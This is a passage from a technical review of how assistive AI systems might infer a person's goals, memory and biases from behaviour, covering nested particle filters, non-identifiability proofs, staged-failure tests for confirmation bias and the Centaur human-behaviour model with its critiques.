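A *particle filter* avoids this problem by keeping a limited number of guesses, called particles, and giving each one a weight. When new evidence arrives, the filter raises the weight of the guesses that made that evidence likely and lowers the weight of the rest. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) used this method to infer someone's goal while they are still acting. Each particle held a possible goal and a partial plan. A basic filter can't find an answer that is missing from its guesses, so *Infinite Ends from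 Finite Samples* adds new guesses about the goal after each action.

Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which has two layers. Each outer particle is a possible decay rate and has its own set of inner particles, which are possible states of the user's memory at that rate. The inner particles are like pretend users, grouped by how forgetful they are.

After each step, the filter gives every pretend user the new observation the actual user received, and makes them forget at random at their group's decay rate. It then works out what each of them would believe and how likely they would be to take the action the actual user took. Pretend users who would probably have done the same gain weight. A decay rate gains weight if the pretend users in its group were, on average, likely to take that action.

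This example of such an update uses invented figures and only two possible rates, 0.1 and 0.7, which start out equally likely. The user has seen the ball and set off up the corridor, but now turns back towards the room. Suppose that 10% of the pretend users in the low-rate group and 80% of those in the high-rate group have forgotten the ball by this point, and that a user turns back with probability 0.7 if they have forgotten it and 0.02 if they remember it.

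At the low rate, the chance of turning back is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.088

At the high rate, it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.564

The probability of the high rate rises from 50% to 87%. The probability that the user has forgotten the ball rises from 45% to 97%, because the pretend users who had forgotten it gained weight in both groups. An assistant needs the 97% to decide whether a reminder would be useful now, and the 87% to judge how long the reminder is likely to last.

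### What the maze experiments found

Zhu and colleagues ran the filter on users with each of the 11 decay rates, five times per rate. After 100 steps, the average error in the estimated rate was about 0.009. By step 45, the error was 90% lower than after the first step, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three runs through the maze.

The filter sometimes took longer to converge. For one user whose true rate was 0.4, it narrowed the possibilities to 0.4 and 0.6, then needed more observations to converge on 0.4 because users with these two rates often act alike.

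The filter only had to choose among 11 values, and the true rate was always one of them. It would have an error of 0.009 if it gave 91% probability to the correct rate and 9% to the next one up. So the result shows that the filter nearly always found the right value on the list, but not that anyone could measure a person's forgetting to two decimal places.

The estimates also depend on how consistently the user acts. In further simulations, the filter reached a low error at several levels of randomness, but in the setting that Zhu and colleagues describe as the noisiest, it learned more slowly and ended with a larger error. This is unsurprising, because turning around is weak evidence of forgetting when the user does it at random.

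### The assistant in the maze

Zhu and colleagues then trained their assistant to use the filter's posterior to decide when to stay silent and when a reminder or recommendation was worth its penalty. They gave the assistant the goal's location, but it had to infer the user's decay rate and current memory.

The assistant learned to intervene rarely when the decay rate was 0.3 or lower. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders, along with some recommendations. From 0.9 upwards, it relied more on recommendations because users would soon forget reminders. In the runs that Zhu and colleagues plotted, moderately forgetful users occasionally got reminders near the end, just before they had to choose an arm. A user with no memory got a single recommendation, at the last step.

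This is sensible behaviour, but it partly follows from how the simulated users respond to help. They always believe a reminder, and they follow a recommendation only when they are unsure what to do. A real person might distrust the reminder, or be confident and wrong. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how often users reached the goal with and without the assistant, so their results show that it gave different help to users with different memories, but not how much that help benefited them.

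The filter was tested only on simulated users, and it was given much information that it would lack about a real person. This included the maze, everything the user saw, and the exact process by which memories vanish, so it had to estimate only the decay rate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. People also confuse memories, and someone who remembers a ball as a box would behave in ways that no decay rate describes well.

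### Choosing what to observe

How quickly a program learns about someone depends on the situations it observes them in. Dubey and colleagues measured this with their simulated planners, which uncover rewards in a branching tree. The program had to identify a planner's horizon and memory capacity together, from six possible combinations. It was right 17% of the time in a tree two levels deep, which is no better than guessing, and 88% of the time in a tree five levels deep.

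Bigger trees also require more clicks from the planner, though. For four of the six combinations, a three-level tree gave the most information per click. That could matter for a real person, who may not want to spend an hour on puzzles so that an assistant can learn about them.

An assistant can also create its own evidence by making suggestions and seeing how the person responds. In their later work on proposals, Zhu and colleagues ask which suggestion reveals the most about how much trouble a person has evaluating changes, the parameter ρ introduced earlier. They measure this with *Fisher information*, which says how sharply the probability of a response depends on the parameter:

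information about ρ = κ² × g(distance)² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the person accepts, and κ and g have the same meaning as before. The g² term is small for minor changes, since these are easy to evaluate whatever ρ is. The p(1 − p) term is small for huge changes, since almost everyone rejects them. The most informative suggestion lies in between, and Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person is more likely to reject it than accept it.

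In the illustration from the previous section, the formula gives 0.24 at distance 1, 4.0 at distance 2 and 12.1 at distance 3, where the person accepts only 18% of the time. It peaks very close to distance 3. An assistant that always makes the suggestion most likely to succeed would therefore learn about this limit slowly.

An assistant can sometimes help a person more by giving up some immediate progress to learn what they prefer. Zhu and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the assistant could make two suggestions and didn't know which of two goals the user preferred. One planner took into account what it would learn from the user's response to the first suggestion. It always began with a smaller step towards one of the goals, and the user ended up at their preferred goal in 81.5% of 200 runs. Another planner looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn. It always suggested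 a goal immediately, and the user ended up at their preferred goal in 55.5% of runs. The average value of the final result differed less, at 4.73 for the first planner and 4.54 for the second, because the wrong goal was still worth 4 to the user and the right one 5.

### Estimating biases in medical decisions

All the choices so far in this section came from simulations or fictional characters. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) also applied its method to records of real medical care. The investigator specifies a reward function that the decision-maker ought to pursue, and the program estimates how the decision-maker's behaviour departs from it. Evans and colleagues instead tried to learn what the decision-maker wants. Specifying the reward function avoids some of the ambiguity between wants and biases (the next section covers proofs of how severe that ambiguity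 can be). But if a doctor's aims differ from the investigator's, the program may report those aims as a bias.

Jarrett and colleagues estimate three parameters. *Flexibility* is how readily a person departs from a default way of acting to get a better result. *Optimism* is how far the person's view of the world leans towards things turning out well. *Adaptivity* is how freely the person changes their beliefs when the evidence is surprising.

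The method was first tried on simulated doctors. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70% of the time. The doctor gains 10 for a correct diagnosis, loses 36 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for each test. After two positive tests, the probability of illness is 84%, and after three it is 93%. An unbiased doctor waits for the third test. A doctor who is too optimistic about what the tests reveal stops after two. A doctor with low adaptivity also stops after two, because they read the tests correctly but settle for less certainty.

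Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not distinguish these two doctors. Because it didn't allow for bias, it attributed both early diagnoses to a lack of concern about mistakes. In the reward function that Jarrett and colleagues set, the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. The standard method estimated this ratio at 2.7 for the optimistic doctor and 2.6 for the other, a difference well within the margin of error. Jarrett and colleagues' method, trained on 1,000 simulated cases, did distinguish them. The distinction would presumably matter to anyone trying to help, because information about how often the tests are wrong might correct the optimistic doctor, but the other doctor already interprets the results correctly.

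The real records came from 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running research study. Every six months, clinicians chose whether to order an MRI scan. Jarrett and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition. They estimated a parameter that is larger when clinicians are less optimistic. It was 3.9 for all patients together, about 600 for patients with a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's, about 920 for women and about 2,270 for patients over 75. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much less optimistic about these groups, and note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

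Optimism in this model is one divided by the parameter, so it is 0.26 for all patients and below 0.002 for each of the three groups. By this estimate, clinicians are almost perfectly neutral in all three groups, so the gap between parameter values of 600 and 2,270 probably means little.

These estimates are also harder to interpret than those from the simulations, where Jarrett and colleagues had set the biases themselves. Patients in a research study may get scans because the study's timetable calls for them, and the program would then count those scans as a clinician's decisions. Jarrett and colleagues describe the parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and make no claim about what happens in a clinician's head. The estimates can show where decisions differ between groups of patients, but someone would still have to ask the clinicians why they differ.

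## When can a bias not be told apart from a preference?

Two explanations of a person's behavior can differ on what the person wants and still predict exactly the same choices. Observing more choices doesn't help, because each one supports both explanations equally. *Identifiability* refers to whether enough data of a given kind would single out the true values of the unknowns.

Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on β multiplied by the difference in their values. Someone who takes the train instead of the bus 95% of the time may value the train 3 units more and choose carelessly (β = 1), or value it only 1 unit more and choose carefully (β = 3). Both explanations predict the same choices, so we can't tell which is right by observing more of these journeys.

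An assistant that only has to recommend the train or the bus can ignore this ambiguity, because the person prefers the train either way. But if a designer has set the annoyance of a reminder at 2, the reminder is worth giving if it saves the person from losing 3, but not if it saves them from losing 1. If β could be negative, even which option the person prefers would be in doubt, since a person who prefers the bus by 3 and has β = −1 also takes the train 95% of the time. Modellers exclude that case because it seems absurd, although the observed journeys are consistent with it.

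The occasional bus rides could also be either mistakes or preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that infers what people want from sequences of decisions. In the economists' models, people make no mistakes, so someone who takes the bus has a reason that the observer can't see, such as a friend on board. Some machine-learning models treat the same ride as an error. Both interpretations can lead to the Boltzmann formula, so an assistant can't use the formula to decide whether to prevent the bus rides or respect them.

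### Any behaviour fits any aim

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is much more general. They suppose that an observer knows a person's whole policy π, and so can predict what the person will do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, they choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Perfect prediction of a person's behavior therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

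An assistant also can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Its *regret* is the value it loses by not acting optimally for the person's true reward function. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

They describe three explanations that fit any policy but are useless for helping anyone. Take the person who sets out for a vegan restaurant and ends up eating doughnuts:

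| Explanation | What the person wants | How they choose | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action is worth 0 | They do what they do, whatever they want | Help makes no difference |
| Greedy | Exactly what they do: each action they take is worth 1, any other 0 | They take the action with the highest immediate reward | They never need help |
| Anti-greedy | Anything else: each action they take is worth −1, any other 0 | They take the action with the lowest immediate reward | They are always wrong and should do something else |

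All three predict the choice of doughnuts, and everything else this person will ever do, just as accurately as the sensible explanation that the person prefers the restaurant but gave in to temptation.

### Why simplicity does not help

People usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. By this measure, the contrived explanations are among the simplest.

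Running any explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The greedy explanation is barely longer than that program, because it adds just one instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks and another to take the action with the highest reward. It stays this short even if the shortest program for the policy works by calculating what a tempted restaurant-lover would do, because the greedy explanation can contain that program and treat its output as what the person wants.

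Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R explain the behaviour, so do the reward function −R and a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying p. The second explanation is longer only by these two sign changes.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to get the size of every such effect right. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about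 gambles, people differed on which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation. Some obvious repairs fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent explanation among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three, but an explanation that combines the indifferent one in half of all situations with the greedy one in the rest could still meet that requirement.

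### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* that observation alone can't supply. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of them because people's judgements often agree.

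One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a strong hand, and only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting as if he holds it. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

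Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell a bias from a preference. One possible procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. But they could tell these apart only if they knew what each part of the procedure stands for, which is hard to establish in a brain. Most people would consider the question settled if they watched Alice play when she already knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they would be relying on many assumptions about her.

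This is less of a worry for an assistant built for a narrow task, because its user model allows only a few planners, whereas the theorem allows every conceivable one. In the maze experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the program knew the user's goal and chose among 11 rates of forgetting. Those options included none of the contrived explanations, so the program could identify a rate from the user's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can do well on problems specified this fully.

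For rated chess, the assumption that players want to win is safe enough that the theorem hardly matters in practice. But that assumption comes from what we know about chess players, not from their moves, and a program that applied it to a parent deliberately losing to a child would mistake many intentional bad moves for blunders. The theorem is more of a problem for food, money and smoking, where people often do just like what they choose. An assistant that assumes otherwise may end up correcting a preference.

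### When the bias is known exactly

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that a person's preferences can remain ambiguous even when we know how that person errs, at least for people who discount the future hyperbolically. The results are mathematical and involve no human or simulated subjects.

In their example, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two steps, the person can go home instead (0). Each reward arrives one step after the previous one, and the person has the hyperbolic discount described earlier, with γ = 1 per step.

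When deciding whether to join: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

When deciding whether to exercise: −16 + 30/2 = −1

A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the *resolute* person, who exercises as originally planned.

Suppose a second person, whose figures are invented, has the same discount as the naive person but different aims. They enjoy owning a membership (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1) and get nothing from it afterwards (0). They value joining at +1, because they plan to skip the exercise, and value exercising at −1. The naive person assigns the same two values, so under the Boltzmann rule with the same β, both people make every choice with the same probabilities.

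The two people need very different help. Without discounting, the first does best by joining and exercising, for a total of 13, so an assistant might reasonably encourage them to exercise. The second does best by joining and going home, and would find that encouragement a nuisance. Even an assistant that knew γ, β and the person's naivety exactly, and watched them forever, couldn't tell which of the two it was helping.

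Skalse and Abate show that in nearly every environment of the kind they study, whatever a person's true reward function is, another one leads to the same behaviour but has a different best plan under exponential discounting. The exception is when the assistant discounts the first step exactly as the person does, but then it has the same impatience it is supposed to correct.

The program built by Evans and colleagues did separate temptation from preference in its doughnut examples. They avoided this ambiguity by assuming that only places to eat carry rewards, which ruled out the possibility that someone takes a longer route because they like the street. That assumption is sensible for a made-up town but would be harder to defend for a real one.

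### People who are still learning what they like

Someone who is still finding out what they like makes mistakes that should fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer could learn from such a person, which depends on how the person learns. Its results are also proofs and involve no human subjects.

A *no-regret* learner is one whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can find out which option such a person prefers, but in general nothing more. For example, someone who orders soup every day may love soup and hate everything else on the menu, or may like every dish equally and order soup out of habit. They lose nothing in either case, so watching them for longer will never rule out either explanation, and the observer won't know what to suggest if the soup runs out.

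The other kind follows the Boltzmann rule, applied to estimates that approach the true values. This person keeps choosing the less valuable options now and then, and those choices show how much the options differ:

value of a − value of b = (1/β) × ln(frequency of a / frequency of b)

If someone eventually settles into watching thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, then at β = 1 they value thrillers 1.25 units more than comedies, and comedies 0.69 units more than westerns. An observer can infer the sizes of these differences only because the person sometimes picks a genre they like less, so someone who never slips is harder to learn about. But the observer has to know β in advance, because at β = 2 both differences would be half as large. This is the same ambiguity as in the train and bus example.

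### A bias that looks like a different world

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who, unlike the learners in that work, don't see the results of their choices accurately. The paper simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. To choose, the person draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a method known as *Thompson sampling*. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

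The person misperceives results at fixed rates. A success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure passes for a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ then seems to have the rate

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Suppose a person recognizes 90% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option with a true success rate of 0.8 seems to succeed at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and one with a true rate of 0.6 seems to succeed at a rate of 0.62. This person acts exactly like an unbiased person choosing between options with true rates of 0.76 and 0.62.

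The proof compares the two people choice by choice. They start with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same probabilities. Whatever they choose, each is equally likely to record a success, so their updated beliefs also have the same probabilities, and so do their next choices. This continues forever, so an observer who starts at 50% stays at 50%. Biechy and colleagues confirmed this by training classifiers on simulated records of up to 800 choices. The classifiers were right 50% of the time.

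In this example the bias does little harm, because the better option still looks better. But in one of the cases Biechy and colleagues simulated, the person recognises only 30% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes. True success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 would then look like 0.4 and 0.5, so the person would come to favour the worse option. If a success is a meal that does the person good, for example, an observer couldn't tell whether the person misjudges their meals or does better on different food.

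The result depends heavily on hiding the outcomes from the observer. In the same simulations, an observer who saw the true outcomes could work out which person was biased. Biechy and colleagues argue that an assistant usually can't see the outcomes, which seems right for a meal or a conversation. The argument is less convincing for investments or medical tests, where someone records the outcomes.

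### Exposing confirmation bias with staged failures

Confirmation bias works differently, because the misperception grows with the person's confidence. In one set of simulations by Biechy and colleagues, a person who expects an option to succeed with probability m mistakes a failure for a success with probability

1 − (1 − m)²

Someone who expects success half the time misreads 75% of failures. If they expect it 90% of the time, they misread 99% of failures and have almost no chance of finding out that they are wrong. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the simulated person got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another option succeeded 80% of the time.

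If the observer can interfere, the same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. The observer makes the person's favourite option fail several times in a row and watches what they choose next. Suppose the person starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect success 83% of the time. After 16 staged failures, an unbiased person expects success 5/22 of the time, or 23%, and will probably try something else. A person who mistook every failure for a success expects 21/22, or 95%, and keeps choosing the same option.

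Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough series of failures will distinguish the two types to any desired reliability, provided that the biased person is already confident enough. In their main simulation, an observer who initially considered both types equally likely could identify the type about 95% of the time after 16 failures. The test took 27 rounds when the observer could make the option fail whenever the person chose it but couldn't force them to keep choosing it.

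Those numbers are for an extreme bias. With that simulation's settings, a person who expects success 83% of the time notices about 3 failures in 10,000. As the bias gets weaker, the two types behave more alike, and for some weaker biases 600 rounds weren't enough to tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would drive many real users away. Whether anyone should stage failures for real people is a separate question.

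The test can also fail completely for fixed misperception. A person who sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one (v = 0) recognizes every staged failure, as an unbiased person would. Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of staged failures can distinguish this person from an unbiased one.

The earlier example, with v = 0.2, lies in between. That person would see about three of 16 staged failures as successes and end up expecting a 37% chance of success, against 23% for the unbiased person. So the failures give an observer some information, but nobody has proved how much, or how many failures the observer would need. Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether choices alone, with no interference, would eventually reveal confirmation bias.

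### Using tasks where the aim is known

Every way around these results adds information that the choices alone don't contain. In a problem with ten states and three actions, a person's policy supplies 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's formula there are 321 values to infer, covering the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

Sometimes the observer already knows the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption let them infer the players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. But if a player had another aim, such as saving energy for the next set, the researchers would mistake it for a false belief.

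Knowing a person's rewards in some tasks might also help to infer them in others. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to act as the planner on tasks where they supplied the reward function, then used it to infer unknown rewards on new tasks. Supplying the rewards rules out the indifferent explanation, because a planner that ignores rewards can't explain why behaviour changes when the rewards do. But the method assumes that people make the same mistakes in both sets of tasks, and someone who plans well at chess may still plan badly for retirement.

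A weaker version fixes the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this an *anchor action*, and describe a study of serialised fiction that set the reward for quitting the story at zero. If the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also known, the anchor is enough to recover all the other rewards, but the model still fits the behaviour perfectly if the anchor is wrong.

Suppose a reader continues to the next episode of a serial 73% of the time. At β = 1, this means continuing is worth 1 more than quitting. If quitting is worth 0, continuing is worth 1, and they enjoy the story. But if quitting is worth −3 because they can't bear not knowing what happens, continuing is worth −2, and they might have been happier never starting. An assistant that assumed quitting was worth 0 when it was worth −3 would recommend another serial.

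### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Shah and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require knowing any of the rewards. They first trained the network to plan almost optimally, then adjusted it and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. They hoped the fitting would stop at a sensible explanation near the starting point, far from the anti-greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try.

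The demonstrators were simulated and had biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. Learning the planner led to better estimates of their rewards than assuming the wrong bias did, but this gain was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Better networks might shrink that loss, but the assumption would still be least accurate for the people who most need help. For example, the nearest explanation that fits a daily smoker who wishes to quit would still be that they like smoking.

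### Asking

An assistant can also ask people what they want, and the form of the question matters. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person prefers the clip where the robot goes left, because they wrongly believe that the left edge leads round to the right side, where the treasure is. A program that assumes the person knows the map would infer that they like the left edge for its own sake.

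Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as the rewards collected during it plus V, the person's own estimate of how well things will go from where the clip ends. The mistaken belief about the map then affects V but not the rewards. This can work because when two clips end in the same square, V is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice between them reflects only the rewards collected along the way.

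Any rewards and V that fit all of a person's comparisons provably give the right rewards, under two assumptions. A reward function must describe the person's preferences over whole futures, and the person must judge each clip by the future they imagine following it, using one consistent but possibly wrong picture of the world. However, the theory adds up rewards with essentially no discounting, so it doesn't cover someone who gives in to temptation.

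Questions can also reveal whether someone overlooked part of a task or didn't care about it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug gets to people. Their program looks for features, such as this distance, that the demonstrations left unclear, and discards what it had inferred about them. It then shows the person two movements that differ in one of these features, tells them to focus on it, and asks which movement they prefer.

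In simulations, discarding those inferences improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both discarding them and the instruction about where to look significantly improved the estimates of what people wanted, and each made the other more effective.

Asking people what they value makes their answers the standard, but those answers also have biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Telling someone to think about the distance between the mug and other people may remind them of something they care about, or make them care more than they otherwise would.

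### Changing the situation

An experiment can separate two explanations that predict different responses to a change. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if a person follows the Boltzmann rule with a known discount factor, observing them in two environments that work differently enough reveals their rewards up to a constant. But experiments can't rule out the contrived explanations. A policy covers every situation, including the experimental ones, so the greedy explanation will also fit whatever the person does there. The observer still has to start from a short list of plausible explanations.

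If the benefits of exercise arrived on the same day, the two gym members would behave differently. The first would value exercising at −16 + 30 = +14 and would usually do it, while the second would still value it at −1. Raising the membership fee by 2 would not distinguish them, because it lowers the value of joining from +1 to −1 for both. The gym can therefore predict the effect of a higher fee without knowing what its members want, but an assistant deciding whether to urge one of them to exercise needs to know.

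## Can models trained on human behaviour predict a person's mistakes?

Instead of writing down how people err, a developer can train a large model on records of human choices and let it learn the errors. The model receives a description of the situation and what the person has done so far, and gives a probability to each possible next choice. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become more probable. The usual score is the average *negative log-likelihood* over N choices, where lower is better:

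NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(choice | situation and earlier choices)

A model that always assigns 50% probability to the person's next choice has a log loss of 0.69, and lower is better. If people reliably make some mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting it. But the formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from other choices.

### Language models expect people to be rational

An ordinary chatbot might not need this training, since it has already processed a lot of text about how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The human data covered 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, each answered by at least 15 people.

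When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble a person would choose, it predicted the one with the higher average payoff about 97% of the time. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always choosing that gamble, while people's actual choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61. The smallest Llama model's predictions followed the rule much less closely (0.57), but they also matched people's choices less well. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers became less rational and closer to what people do.

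In a second task, the models inferred people's preferences from their choices. They compared 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with a ranking that assumes people are rational apart from some noise, and 0.97 with a ranking by human volunteers. People also tend to assume that others choose sensibly, so a chatbot's explanation of someone's behaviour may sound right to other people while making the same mistaken assumption.

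These figures are for models that are now several generations old. A news report, TechWorld BD's *AI models overestimate human rationality in strategic games* (2025), covers a later test that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the game tested, players try to guess a number that depends on everyone else's guesses, and both models predicted more strategic reasoning than most people show.

Other recent tests measure what the models choose themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, behaved much like a program that maximises average winnings (correlations of 0.86 to 1). None of the leading models resembled people closely, and the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42. However, the test used variations on only three pairs of gambles. A model that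 chooses rationally could also still predict that a person won't.

"Too rational" is also not always the right description. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, models took the place of people in operations experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) measures how strongly they reacted to new information, with these results:

| Conditions | Rational reaction | People | Four language models |
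|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.71 |

The models were more rational than people in stable conditions and less rational in unstable ones, because they reacted less in both.

The largest test of prediction uses Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, which *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, *base* models, which have only learned to predict text, predicted people better in nearly every comparison than versions that developers had trained further. The versions trained to reason did worst, and the gap grew with each generation of the Qwen models. A developer might therefore do better to give an assistant a separate model for predicting its user.

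### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model built to predict human behaviour. Its training data, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions and every response. They then kept the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B fixed and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training, they scored the model only on how well it predicted the words that recorded people's responses.

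They tested it on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training, then on experiments that differed from the training data. The cognitive models in the comparison were established ones, such as prospect theory and models of learning from reward. The scores are negative log-likelihoods:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
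| Familiar task, new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing repeatedly among three options, after training on two or on more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur's score is equivalent to giving people's actual responses a 64% probability, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The gap in the third row is larger because the cognitive model's parameters came from a two-option task, and the model did little better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10. Centaur predicted answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, but its score is equivalent to giving the actual answer only a 19% probability.

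The comparison with the cognitive models somewhat favoured Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for everybody, so a cognitive model couldn't account for a participant who was unusually averse to losses. Centaur had each participant's earlier choices in its input and could adjust to them. An assistant like those described earlier would estimate the parameters for each person, so Centaur's advantage over it would probably be smaller.

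Centaur's training data, Psych-101, also contains little about participants beyond their choices. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks information such as age and personality, and that it draws heavily on educated people in rich Western countries. Psych-201 adds age, nationality and questionnaire answers, along with more studies of children and of other cultures.

### Does Centaur understand the task?

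Several critics doubt that Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur did best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to press J every time, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the person pressed, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

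The order to press J seems the least convincing of these tests. The people in the records never received that order, so a good predictor should ignore it once the record shows them pressing other keys. The result with only the keys is more convincing, because a string of letters doesn't show what the person stood to gain or lose. But Centaur did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it does make some use of the task description. People also tend to repeat earlier choices, so a model that relies on this habit could predict a person well until the situation gives them a reason to change.

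A second group of critics argues that good predictions would not make Centaur a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves in implausible ways when given absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method would probably work on any data with regular patterns, human or not.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about a task that separates two ways of learning. Some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, some plan using what they know about how the task works, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated choices vary in a similar way, but the model has no explicit mechanism for this kind of planning. Its choices can therefore look like those of a person who plans, but this doesn't show that it reached them in the same way.

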